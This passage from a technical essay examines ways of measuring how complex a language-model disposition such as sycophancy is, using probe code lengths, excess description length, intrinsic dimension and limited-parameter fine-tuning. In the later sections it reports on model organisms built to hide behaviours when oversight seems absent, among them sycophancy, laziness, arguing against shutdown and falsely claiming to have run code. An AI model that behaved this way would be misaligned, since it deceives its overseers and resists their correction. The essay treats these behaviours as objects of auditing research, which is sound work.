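The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so the probe saves 520. But this is a fair comparison only if the model yields about half the time. If it yields in 12.5% of conversations, as one of Blank and colleagues' models did, a code based on that frequency alone takes about 544 bits, and the probe would save only 64.

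The total also grows with the number of conversations. Another 1,000 at 0.3 bits each would add 300 bits without any change in the model. Reporting the bits per label for each block, or the share of bits saved, is therefore better than treating 480 bits as the size of the disposition.

Voita and Titov suggest a way to separate the description length of the probe from that of the labels. If the probe trained on all 1,000 labels could encode them at 0.25 bits each (another invented figure), the labels would account for 250 bits and the probe for the other 230. Donoway and colleagues describe this split as a precursor of excess description length, their measure for fine-tuning data. But the split is a heuristic. *Requential Coding* (2026) points out that the remainder isn't a valid code for the model, so we can't treat the 230 bits as a message from which Bob could rebuild the probe.

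Mistaken labels also lengthen the code, because they act as noise when the probe is trained. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, ran nearly this experiment, with trivia questions and four styles of pushback. Grading replies by whether they contained the correct answer understated the capitulation rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a model that gives in often mentions the answer it is abandoning. The four conversations about each question are also near-duplicates, so Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions when testing a probe. An online code similarly needs to keep all the conversations about a question in one block. Otherwise the probe may predict the label by recognizing the question.

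### Predicting when and making it happen

The 480 bits measure how easily a chosen family of probes can read the label from the model's activations, given a chosen training method and set of conversations. They may be a poor measure of the disposition's complexity.

If a model gives in to every objection, its labels take almost no bits to encode after the first block, whether the tendency came from one sentence in a prompt or from a year of training. If a model gives in at random half the time, no probe can predict its labels, so the code takes the full 1,000 bits, even though "yield with probability one half" is a very short description. The code's length measures how hard it is to predict when the model gives in, while program length measures how hard it is to make it give in, and there is no reason for the two to rise and fall together.

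Aamir and Bin Adil's results show that a model can clearly have a disposition that a linear probe can barely read. Their two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, gave in to pushback in 43.1% and 41.8% of the conversations they had started correctly, but a linear probe could hardly predict which conversations those would be. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case where the model yields above a random case where it holds firm, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.582 for one model, barely above what shuffled labels could produce, and 0.548 for the other, no better than shuffled labels. The same procedure detected whether the prompt contained any pushback with a perfect score of 1.000.

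A code built on their probe would probably save almost nothing, but that doesn't show that sycophancy in these models is complex. The sycophancy may arise during the reply, or the signal may lie elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge.

Their pilot run also illustrates an advantage of the online code. With 52 conversations and 1,536 activations per conversation, the probe scored 0.81 on its training data and 0.53 on questions it had not seen. An online code always encodes a block before the probe trains on it, so fitting the training data does not by itself shorten the code.

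This code length also differs from the definitions used so far because it doesn't involve a base model. The activations come from the finished model, which already has the disposition. One could run the same conversations through the base model and try to predict the finished model's labels from the base model's activations. If that code were equally short, the information that separates the two kinds of conversation would have been present before the model acquired the disposition.

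### Readable but unused

Even a short code doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained linear probes to separate sycophantic from firm replies in Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy reached 99.6% on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) and 97.3% on the feed-forward blocks, which process each word position separately. These scores are far above Aamir and Bin Adil's, perhaps partly because the labeled examples include the model's second answer, and detecting that a model has given in is easier than predicting that it will.

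Genadi and colleagues then tried to change the behavior by pushing the activations away from the direction each probe had found. Without intervention, 42.6% of the answers were correct after the user's challenge. Although the feed-forward probe was 97.3% accurate, using its direction lowered this to 39.6%, while a random direction at the same location raised it to 45.1%. Directions from a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, raised it to 53.6%.

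The same gap appears with a probe for truth. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a model's activations into 16,384 more specific features. They ranked these features by how much weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12% of their features. Deleting the shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

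Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that some methods for reducing gender bias made a model's outputs less biased while making gender easier to read from its activations. They cite 2022 work by Orgad and colleagues in which MDL compression tracked bias in practical tasks better than other internal measures did, so readability and behavior are sometimes related.

### Controls, interventions and a choice of probes

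Control labels test whether the probe has memorized its answers. For sycophancy, the researcher could shuffle "yields" and "holds firm" among the conversations about each question, as Aamir and Bin Adil did, and check that the code no longer compresses the labels. This test doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because a probe can pass it by reading a real signal that the model doesn't use.

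That requires an intervention, and some interventions succeed, such as Genadi and colleagues' on attention heads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares how well three directions for giving in, and a random direction, change the behavior. The most effective direction came from pairs of replies with an explicit phrase of agreement or disagreement added, and it also kept the model's text the most coherent.

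A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may still use the activations at that location. In a study of syntax, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), pushing along the probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, but replacing one sentence's activations with another's at the same location did affect behavior. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse problem in image models that count objects, where swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count although probes could read little from them. A model can therefore use information even when the probe's code for it is long.

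Another option is to erase the information, though the measured effect depends on how much worse the model's output can get. Pagani and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to tell high from low frequencies, and the error in the generated frequency rose from 137.7 to at most 140.8. This increase has to be judged against a small possible range, because the forecasts were already poor and, by their estimate, losing all frequency information would have raised the error only to about 145.

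Even after all these tests, the score still depends on the probe family. Li (2026) notes in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* that an MDL score combines the information in the activations with the complexity and biases of the decoder. Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten settings, but these were all small networks with one or two hidden layers, so a linear probe might not agree. Very flexible probes carry a different risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, cites evidence that a complex enough mapping can make even a random network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. It recommends simple probes with random baselines.

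The practical solution is to report results for several probe families. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this for a capability, predicting from the prompt's activations whether a model will write correct code. The linear probe scored 0.881, no nonlinear probe scored higher, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. For sycophancy in reasoning models, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports results for linear and nonlinear predictors, along with a keyword rule that did little better than chance. To get a single number from several families, the researcher can include the choice of probe in the code. Telling Bob which of ten probes to use takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and specifying one of 28 layers takes about 4.8 more.

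The choice of conversations can matter as much. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trains a probe on prompts that suggest a wrong answer, then applies it unchanged to conversations in which the user objects afterwards. The probe still ranked the replies fairly well, with AUROC of 0.79 and 0.82, but its cutoff between the two labels no longer worked. Code length depends on the probabilities, not just their order, so such a probe could produce a long code until it was trained on enough new labels to correct the cutoff.

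An intervention that works also provides a description of the kind discussed earlier, because a program that adds a fixed direction to one layer has a countable length. For a model with 1,536 activations per layer, the direction takes 24,576 bits at 16 bits per number, plus a few more for the layer and the strength. If the modified model reaches the threshold, that length plus the length of the script is an upper bound on the disposition's task complexity, which the 480 bits cannot be.

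## How many bits of training data does it take to teach the disposition?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a base model on conversations in which the assistant gives in to a user who is wrong, until the model does the same. The prequential code gives the number of bits in those training replies, but most of the bits encode wording that the model never learns to predict. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, subtracts them. For n training examples,

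EDL = −Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test.

Here pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of reply yᵢ to conversation xᵢ under a model trained only on the earlier examples. L_test is the average number of bits the final model takes to encode the reply to a new conversation of the same kind.

Once Alice has sent Bob the replies, he can train on them for as many more passes as they have agreed, without another message. If Bob had started with the final model, n such replies would have taken only about n · L_test bits. The EDL is the number of extra bits Alice had to send because he started with the base model. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the information about this kind of conversation that training put into the weights.

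They also call EDL a valid description length, which is only loosely true. As with the split of a probe's code, Bob can't rebuild the final model from the EDL bits alone, because he needs the complete replies to train on.

The definition of EDL does not involve damaging the model, so one can measure EDL first and robustness separately. The number of bits needed to train the disposition away would already measure its persistence under further training, so it would not be independent of robustness.

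### A calculation from a loss curve

In an invented example, the training set has 200 conversations, and the researcher scores only the word that gives the assistant's final answer. The base model gives the user's wrong answer a probability of 1/8, so the first labels take 3 bits each. After training, each label in a new conversation takes 0.15 bits.

| Training examples | Average bits per label | Total bits | Bits above 0.15 per label |
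|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.0 | 30 | 28.5 |
| 11–20 | 2.0 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 21–50 | 1.0 | 30 | 25.5 |
| 51–100 | 0.4 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 120 | 90.0 |

The prequential code takes 120 bits. Encoding 200 new labels with the final model would take 200 × 0.15 = 30 bits, so the EDL is 120 − 30 = 90 bits. On a plot of loss against the number of examples, the 120 bits are the area under the curve, and the 90 bits are the part of that area above a horizontal line at 0.15. More than half of the EDL comes from the first 20 examples.

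### Surplus description length and example counts

EDL adapts surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney, Song and colleagues proposed for probes in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). They objected that ordinary code length depends on how many labels the experimenter happens to have, and that even the ranking of two sets of activations can change as that number grows. On the part-of-speech task that Voita and Titov had used, ELMo's layer 0 gave the shortest code for 461 examples, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was much shorter, at 52,649 nats against 92,403 for layer 0.

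For SDL, the experimenter chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and adds up only the loss above it:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples. The sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples, but if more data never makes the loss worse, it stops growing once the loss reaches ε. At a tolerance of 0.1, layer 1 had an SDL of 2,765 nats and layer 2 had 7,070. Layer 0 never reached the tolerance, so its 40,883 nats are only a lower bound. In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.4 bits gives an SDL of 26 + 16 + 18 = 60 bits.

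Donoway and colleagues use a version of SDL that subtracts L*, the lowest loss any model of the same kind could achieve. Nobody knows L* for a language model. EDL replaces it with the loss the final model actually achieves, so the researcher needs only the losses from the first pass through the data and a test set. The two are related by

EDL = SDL − n · (L_test − L*),

which means that EDL is never larger than this version of SDL. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example vanishes if training approaches the best possible loss as the data grows. The totals can still differ, because even a tiny gap in loss is multiplied by n.

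Because EDL replaces the target with the achieved loss, a low EDL can mean either that a disposition is simple or that the model hardly learned it. If training fails completely, the final loss equals the initial loss and the EDL is about zero. SDL avoids this ambiguity by giving a lower bound when the model misses the tolerance. An EDL for a disposition should come with the final model's score, and it makes sense to compare only runs that reach the same threshold.

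A cruder measure is the number of training examples needed. Whitney and colleagues define ε sample complexity as the smallest number of examples after which the expected loss is at most ε. In the invented example, it is about 50 at a tolerance of 0.4. One can also define it with a score other than loss, such as the share of conversations in which the model yields, which suits a disposition with a threshold. But sample complexity counts all examples equally, whether their labels take 3 bits or 0.1. On the part-of-speech task, layer 2 needed about twice as many examples as layer 1, but its SDL was 2.6 times as large. Knowing that a hundred examples were enough therefore tells us little about description length unless we also know how well the base model could already predict them.

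### What adds bits and what does not

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified models of learning, most of which apply to dispositions with little change.

In one example, the labels are random. With k equally likely labels, each takes log₂ k bits to encode during training, and new ones still take log₂ k bits afterwards, so the EDL is zero. The model may memorize every training label, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. For the same reason, EDL can exclude the bits needed to encode unpredictable wording in real replies.

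*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also subtract a final model's code length from the prequential code length, but they apply the final model to the training labels instead of new ones. If a network had memorized random labels perfectly, the difference would be the full n · log₂ k bits. For a disposition, this would count memorized details of particular conversations as part of the tendency. EDL can instead be too low if training continues for too long, because memorization can make the model worse on new conversations. This lowers the EDL and can even make it negative.

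In another toy model, a learner starts with eight equally likely rules, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits. A single example that fits only one rule is enough to identify it, but the example's contribution to the EDL cannot exceed the code length of its label. Donoway and colleagues put this limit at log₂ k bits for k possible labels, which is right only on average. If there are two possible labels and just one of the eight rules predicts "yields", the learner gives that label a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits rather than 1.

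Those 3 bits identify the rule but don't describe it in full. The rule might be an elaborate policy about whom to defer to and when, whose shortest program written from scratch would be thousands of bits long. The EDL can still be 3 bits if the base model already treats that policy as one of eight likely ways to respond. It is reasonable for a description relative to the base model to be far shorter than the rule itself, but this makes a low EDL poor evidence that the rule is simple.

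If learning a rule saves Δ bits per reply but the rule applies to only a fraction π of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only πΔ. For example, Kane and colleagues' hidden sycophancy appears only when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the replies. If such a prompt occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and learning the rule saves 10 bits on each reply to it, the average saving is 0.01 bits per conversation. A training set of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten with the trigger, so the rule could add only about 100 bits to the EDL, however complex it was. SDL with a tolerance of 0.1 bits might not count the rule at all, because a model that had learned everything else might already count as having solved the task.

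A much larger training set would include enough triggers for the rule's full contribution to appear in the total, although the EDL per example would stay small. But the test loss would then have to be very precise. With a million conversations, an error of 0.001 bits per conversation in the test loss changes the EDL by 1,000 bits. Sampling triggered and ordinary conversations in equal numbers is more practical, and the model still has to learn both the behavior and when to show it. The result then describes the disposition on that mixture, so the researcher needs to state the mixture used.

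A disposition can also be a collection of separate habits. Donoway and colleagues imagine a task with K equally common concepts. The model learns each concept from one example, which saves it Δ bits on every later example of that concept. At first, the EDL per example rises, because each newly learned concept improves predictions on new data. It peaks after about 1.79K examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the concepts, and then falls as new examples repeat concepts the model already knows. Total EDL levels off at KΔ. If a model had to learn to yield separately on mathematics, medicine, history and so on, its EDL per example might follow this pattern. If a few conversations about mathematics made it yield on every subject, the EDL per example would fall from the start.

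The last toy model separates what a reply says from its format. Models learn a new format quickly, but it can still add many bits to the EDL early in training. If the loss falls steadily from L bits per reply to zero over m examples, the area under the loss curve is about mL/2 bits. A distinctive style that initially takes 30 bits per reply and 20 examples to learn would add about 300 bits. A decision to yield that initially takes 3 bits per reply and 50 examples to learn would add only about 75, so a researcher who scored whole replies would mostly be measuring style.

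Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. The boundary between format and answer is less clear for sycophancy, because an opening apology might be part of the style or part of giving in. One could first fine-tune the base model on replies in the same style that don't give in, then train it on the sycophantic replies. This would reduce the contribution of style, but it could also make the model more resistant to users and so increase the number of bits needed to teach it to give in.

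### Eliciting and teaching

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), a companion paper, reports the experiments behind this framework. They tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new capability or elicits one it acquired earlier. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple synthetic stories. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

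When a model already had the capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a missing capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an existing capability, but rose at first when training taught a new one, much as in the toy model with many concepts.

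The strongest evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference comes from teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The later task then required roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and its curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. In a control run with shuffled labels, the EDL fell to nearly zero.

In the experiments, low-rank adapters began to do markedly worse than full fine-tuning above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation. For teaching, the threshold was more than 1 bit per parameter. For an adapter with 131,000 parameters, that is about 1,300 to 13,000 bits for elicitation and more than 131,000 for teaching. Lack of storage probably doesn't explain the lower threshold, since GPT-style models trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter,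 according to earlier work cited in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) studies the distinction between elicitation and teaching by counting trained parameters instead of bits.

Many dispositions probably resemble elicited capabilities. A pretrained model that already defers to users in some conversations has little to learn about how to do so, so a few examples might be enough to make it defer more often. Instilling a disposition with an unusual trigger might be more like teaching, because the model has to learn a new condition. These are guesses, since the experiments measured task success, not tendencies.

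Another limitation of EDL is that Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given replies. They say that extending it to preference optimization and reinforcement learning needs further work. Olmo3's natural sycophancy increased during training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so the definition doesn't directly give a number for what that training added. A researcher could fine-tune the earlier checkpoint on the finished model's sycophantic replies, but that would measure the bits needed to teach it to imitate those replies, which could be quite different from what the preference training added.

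### The training method is part of the measure

EDL depends on the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), its learning rate (the size of the updates) and every other training setting. Suppose the researcher in the invented example lowers the learning rate, and the five blocks now take 3.0, 2.7, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4 bits per label. The prequential code rises from 120 to 207 bits. If further passes through the data bring the final test loss to the same 0.15 bits, the EDL nearly doubles, from 90 to 177 bits, even though the final model predicts new labels equally well.

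A larger learning rate often speeds up early learning and shortens the code, but Donoway and colleagues note that it can also make the early predictions worse, which lengthens the code. They call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. This is a good defense if the aim is to study learning. It is less satisfying if the aim is to measure how complex a disposition is, since part of the 177 bits comes only from a poor choice of learning rate.

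The EDL also depends on the order of the examples. If the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, no fixed order gives a shorter code on average, but individual runs vary, with a standard deviation that grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. If the code length of each label varied independently with a standard deviation of about 1 bit, the standard deviation for 200 labels would be about 14 bits, so single runs that gave 90 and 100 bits would not show that one disposition was simpler. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. Two dispositions have different training examples, which can't be put in the same order, so the researcher has to average.

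Comparing two dispositions requires keeping the training method fixed, but that may not be enough. A learning rate that works well for short replies that give in to a user may work badly for long, hedged replies, and another setting could reverse the ranking. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several training methods into one measure, for example by switching between them as the data arrives. A simpler check is to choose a handful of settings before seeing any results and compute both EDLs under each. Picking the lowest EDL for each disposition would be a mistake, because a setting that fails to teach the disposition gives an EDL close to zero. If the ranking holds under every setting, counting only runs that reach the threshold, that is reasonable evidence that one disposition takes less information to teach to that base model. If the ranking changes with the learning rate, the experiment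 has not shown which disposition is simpler.

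## How few parameters need to change?

A researcher can count the numbers that training has to change instead of the bits in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts millions or billions of weights. If the model acquires the disposition even when only a few hundred numbers can change, those numbers and the rule for applying them describe the disposition relative to the base model. Counting them doesn't require damaging the finished model, and it also works for reinforcement learning, whereas EDL so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

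### Intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduced intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. The problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

For a real network, nobody can find the dimension of the solution set with algebra, so Li and colleagues search for it. They train a short list z of d numbers, and a fixed random matrix P spreads these over all the weights:

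θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the starting weights and z starts at zero. With d = 1, the network can move only along a single line through the space of possible weights. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d until the network reaches a target score, and the smallest d that succeeds is the measured intrinsic dimension. In the toy problem, solutions first appear at d = 10, as they should.

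The usual target is 90% of the score that the same network reaches with ordinary training. Li and colleagues first tried to match the full score, but the number of parameters needed varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights, because it depended on tiny differences in accuracy.

A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers (its intrinsic dimension) to classify MNIST digits at the 90% level. Across 20 networks of this type, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. When Li and colleagues gave the training images random labels, a larger network of the same type needed 190,000 trained numbers to memorize them, or 3.8 per label. A measure of simplicity should show this increase, because no short rule describes random labels.

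The count also depends on the network's design. LeNet, which is built to exploit local patterns in images, needed 290 numbers for the ordinary digits. After Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, LeNet needed 1,400. The first network, whose design does not account for which pixels are neighbors, still needed 750.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a pretrained language model as the starting point θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 trained numbers for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar test with questions. Aghajanyan et al. interpret this count as the description length of the task relative to the pretrained model, which is the quantity a researcher would want for a disposition.

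Their threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because it is 90% of the full fine-tuning score, not 90% of the improvement. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing already scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, so the trained numbers have to supply only about three quarters of the improvement. The rule can fail completely for a disposition. If a base model gives in to users 80% of the time and fine-tuning raises this to 85%, the base model is above the 76.5% threshold before any training, and the count of trained numbers needed is zero.

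Every measured count is also an upper bound, since a random subspace may contain a solution that training fails to find. Aghajanyan and colleagues lowered the figure for MRPC from 322 to 207 by using some of the trained numbers to scale the change in each layer. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), the estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer as well as on the task and network.

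### Thirteen numbers for school mathematics

A simpler restriction is to train individual parameters picked at random and leave the rest unchanged. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this on capabilities rather than dispositions. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Between those points, the recovered share follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of parameters grows, and this pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task. Measuring recovery from the pretrained model's score avoids the problem with the 90% rule, but the count still depends heavily on the threshold, and is roughly a hundred times smaller at 50% than at 95%.

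*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the few strongest directions of each weight matrix in the base model and learns only how to recombine them. The recombination is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, so only the sum's coefficients need training, and many weight matrices can share the same coefficients. If all of them do, a single number can adjust the entire model.

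Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after reinforcement learning that trained 13 parameters and rewarded correct final answers. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. With 120 trained parameters, the model reached 95%.

The gain from training the 13 numbers is less clear. The paper's text gives the model's score before this training as 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. A later table, whose baselines come from another group's evaluation, lists 76.0% for a smaller model and 88.2% for this one, which would make the gain under four points. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

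Supervised training did much worse, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce written solutions has to learn their wording as well as what makes them correct, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the rewards, which carry at most one bit per attempted answer, and the wording of the attempts averages out.

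If that is right, reinforcement learning might also greatly reduce the number of parameters that need to change for sycophancy. The reward would be 1 when the model gives in to a mistaken user and 0 when it holds firm, so the model would not need to store the style of example conversations. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other fields.

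Comparing such small updates requires care with the learning rate. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates at every size and kept the best. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which runs TinyLoRA with as few as one trained parameter, explains why one rate doesn't suit all sizes. The Adam optimizer moves each parameter by about the learning rate at every step, so the total movement grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed rate, a small adapter may fail because it has not moved far enough, and the experimenter could mistake this for a lack of capacity.

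### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues applied random-subset training to dispositions to develop an audit method, not to measure description length. An auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden tendency without knowing which prompts trigger it. They hypothesized that a model that already behaves badly in some narrow context would learn to behave badly everywhere more readily than a model without the tendency. To make the difference visible, they restricted how much of the model could change.

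The auditor first collects a few hundred conversations in which an assistant openly shows the behavior, without the trigger. She picks a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and fine-tunes only those for a fixed number of steps, usually 100. Every few steps, another language model grades replies to new prompts for how strongly they show the behavior. She then repeats the procedure with all the trainable parameters and divides one grade by the other:

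R = (grade with fraction p) ÷ (grade with all parameters).

Kane and colleagues call R the Recovered Elicitability. If full training brings the average grade to 50 out of 100 and training 5% of the parameters brings it to 32, R is 0.64. The auditor also needs controls, which can be similar models believed to lack the behavior or other behaviors the same model is believed to lack.

R doesn't subtract the grade the model had before training. A model that starts at 20 and reaches 80 with full training would have an R of 0.25 even if the limited training changed nothing. For one set of experiments, Kane and colleagues also report a corrected version, (grade at p − starting grade) ÷ (full grade − starting grade), which removes this problem.

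#### Five model organisms

The sycophantic model organism described earlier is one of five that Kane and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B. The other four omit obvious risks, leave tasks unfinished ("Laziness" in the paper), argue against being shut down, or recommend tempting quick fixes. An apparent lack of oversight triggers the behavior in all five, and each has a control trained on the same user prompts but with good replies.

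Kane and colleagues fine-tuned each pair on 450 open examples of the behavior, with no mention of oversight. In one sycophancy example, a graduate hears that two friends paid a month's rent or less to break a lease and concludes that this is the standard penalty. The sycophantic reply agrees with the reasoning.

With 5% of the parameters trained, every organism showed its behavior more strongly, on average over three runs, than its control did. Ten prompt-based attacks had failed to distinguish these organisms from their controls. For most behaviors, the gap between organism and control was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change, but for Laziness it was largest between 10% and 50%.

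They then trained all five organisms on all five sets of examples, again at 5%. Four of the organisms recovered nearly the full strength of their own hidden behavior but not of the others. The exception was again Laziness, which all five models learned poorly, including the one that had it. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, since the lazy replies process part of a list and stop, while the other behaviors appear in ordinary prose. Whatever the reason, a model can have a disposition and still need a large update to show it more widely, so a high count doesn't prove that the disposition was absent.

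#### AuditBench

Kane and colleagues built those organisms themselves, so they also tested models from AuditBench, which other researchers had made from Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance to include a model only if it showed its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and if the confidence interval for its lead over Qwen3-14B lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of thirteen models qualified. The two closest to this report's running example, "Defer to users" and "Flattery", did not, so the AuditBench results provide little evidence about sycophancy in the narrow sense.

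The training examples were related to the hidden behaviors but were not instances of them. One model gives uncritical praise to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, but ordinary feedback to everyone else. Its 200 training examples endorse everyday proposals that contradict the evidence, such as a bookshop's plan to adopt a window display that had reduced visits by 9%. The method distinguished all seven models from Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters could change.

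This helps an auditor, who rarely knows the exact behavior to look for. But it makes the result less useful as a description length, because a disposition can be easier to teach to a model that already has a related one.

#### Natural tendencies in Gemma and Qwen

The last experiments involved tendencies that nobody had deliberately installed. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to express apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. Kane and colleagues trained all three on 450 distressed replies to puzzles. Gemma recovered the full level of distress with 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, while the other two did not reach their full levels with 25% or less.

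They also compared distress with two habits that Gemma had no known tendency toward: answering English questions in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Gemma needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn these. The paper reports that 5% was enough for distress in this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the 15% to 25% it reports from the other experiment. The ordering of the behaviors therefore looks more reliable than any particular fraction.

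For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the behavior was claiming to have run code that the model cannot run. An earlier automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that trigger this behavior, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

#### When the separation disappears

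Neither the target model nor its control learns anything if too few parameters can change, and both learn the behavior easily if all of them can. The second result is partly built into the ratio R, which is 1 for every model at 100% by definition, but the unadjusted grades also differed most at intermediate fractions. The useful range varied by behavior, so an auditor has to try several fractions.

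Even the small fractions are large in absolute terms. *How Low Can You Go* reports about 81 million trainable numbers in a rank-32 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 5% of that is about 4 million. The experiments compare models trained with the same fraction and do not look for the smallest update that works. Kane and colleagues list a single learning rate for all the fractions in the Gemma and AuditBench experiments. If each trained number moves equally far per step, training 5% of them moves the weights as a whole about 22% as far as training all of them would (the square root of 0.05). A low grade after 100 steps could partly reflect this slower movement. It affects a target model and its control equally, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the fraction needed to reach a given grade might fall with a higher learning rate.

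Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behavior, or compare it with other audit methods under realistic conditions. The method needs examples of the suspected behavior, and it's unclear how closely these must match the hidden behavior. They tried few candidate behaviors per model. An auditor also can't tell from a positive result which context triggers the behavior.

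### Already present or simple?

The Gemma results suggest that the number of parameters that need to change mostly reflects what the model already tends to do. "Answer in Greek" is a three-word instruction, and a large multilingual model can presumably write Greek well enough to follow it. Emotional distress that builds up over a hard puzzle is much harder to specify. Yet Gemma learned to show distress with fewer parameters, probably because it already tended to do that but not to switch to Greek.

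The 0.00 scores for Qwen are harder to interpret. Its developers presumably trained it not to abuse users or recommend hard drugs, so the limited updates may have had to undo that training as well as teach something new. We therefore can't infer from these scores how complex the two behaviors are.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) stresses that neither the training algorithm nor an improved score shows whether training elicited a behavior already within the model's reach or created a new one. A small number of changed parameters doesn't show this on its own either, though it is more likely if the behavior was elicited.

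Morris and colleagues lean toward elicitation as an explanation of their result. They suggest that the weights may already contain the knowledge needed for the problems, so that training only has to change the style of answering, for example toward longer solutions. Their comparison of model families supports this. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance on the same mathematics problems, so the difference must come from the models. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

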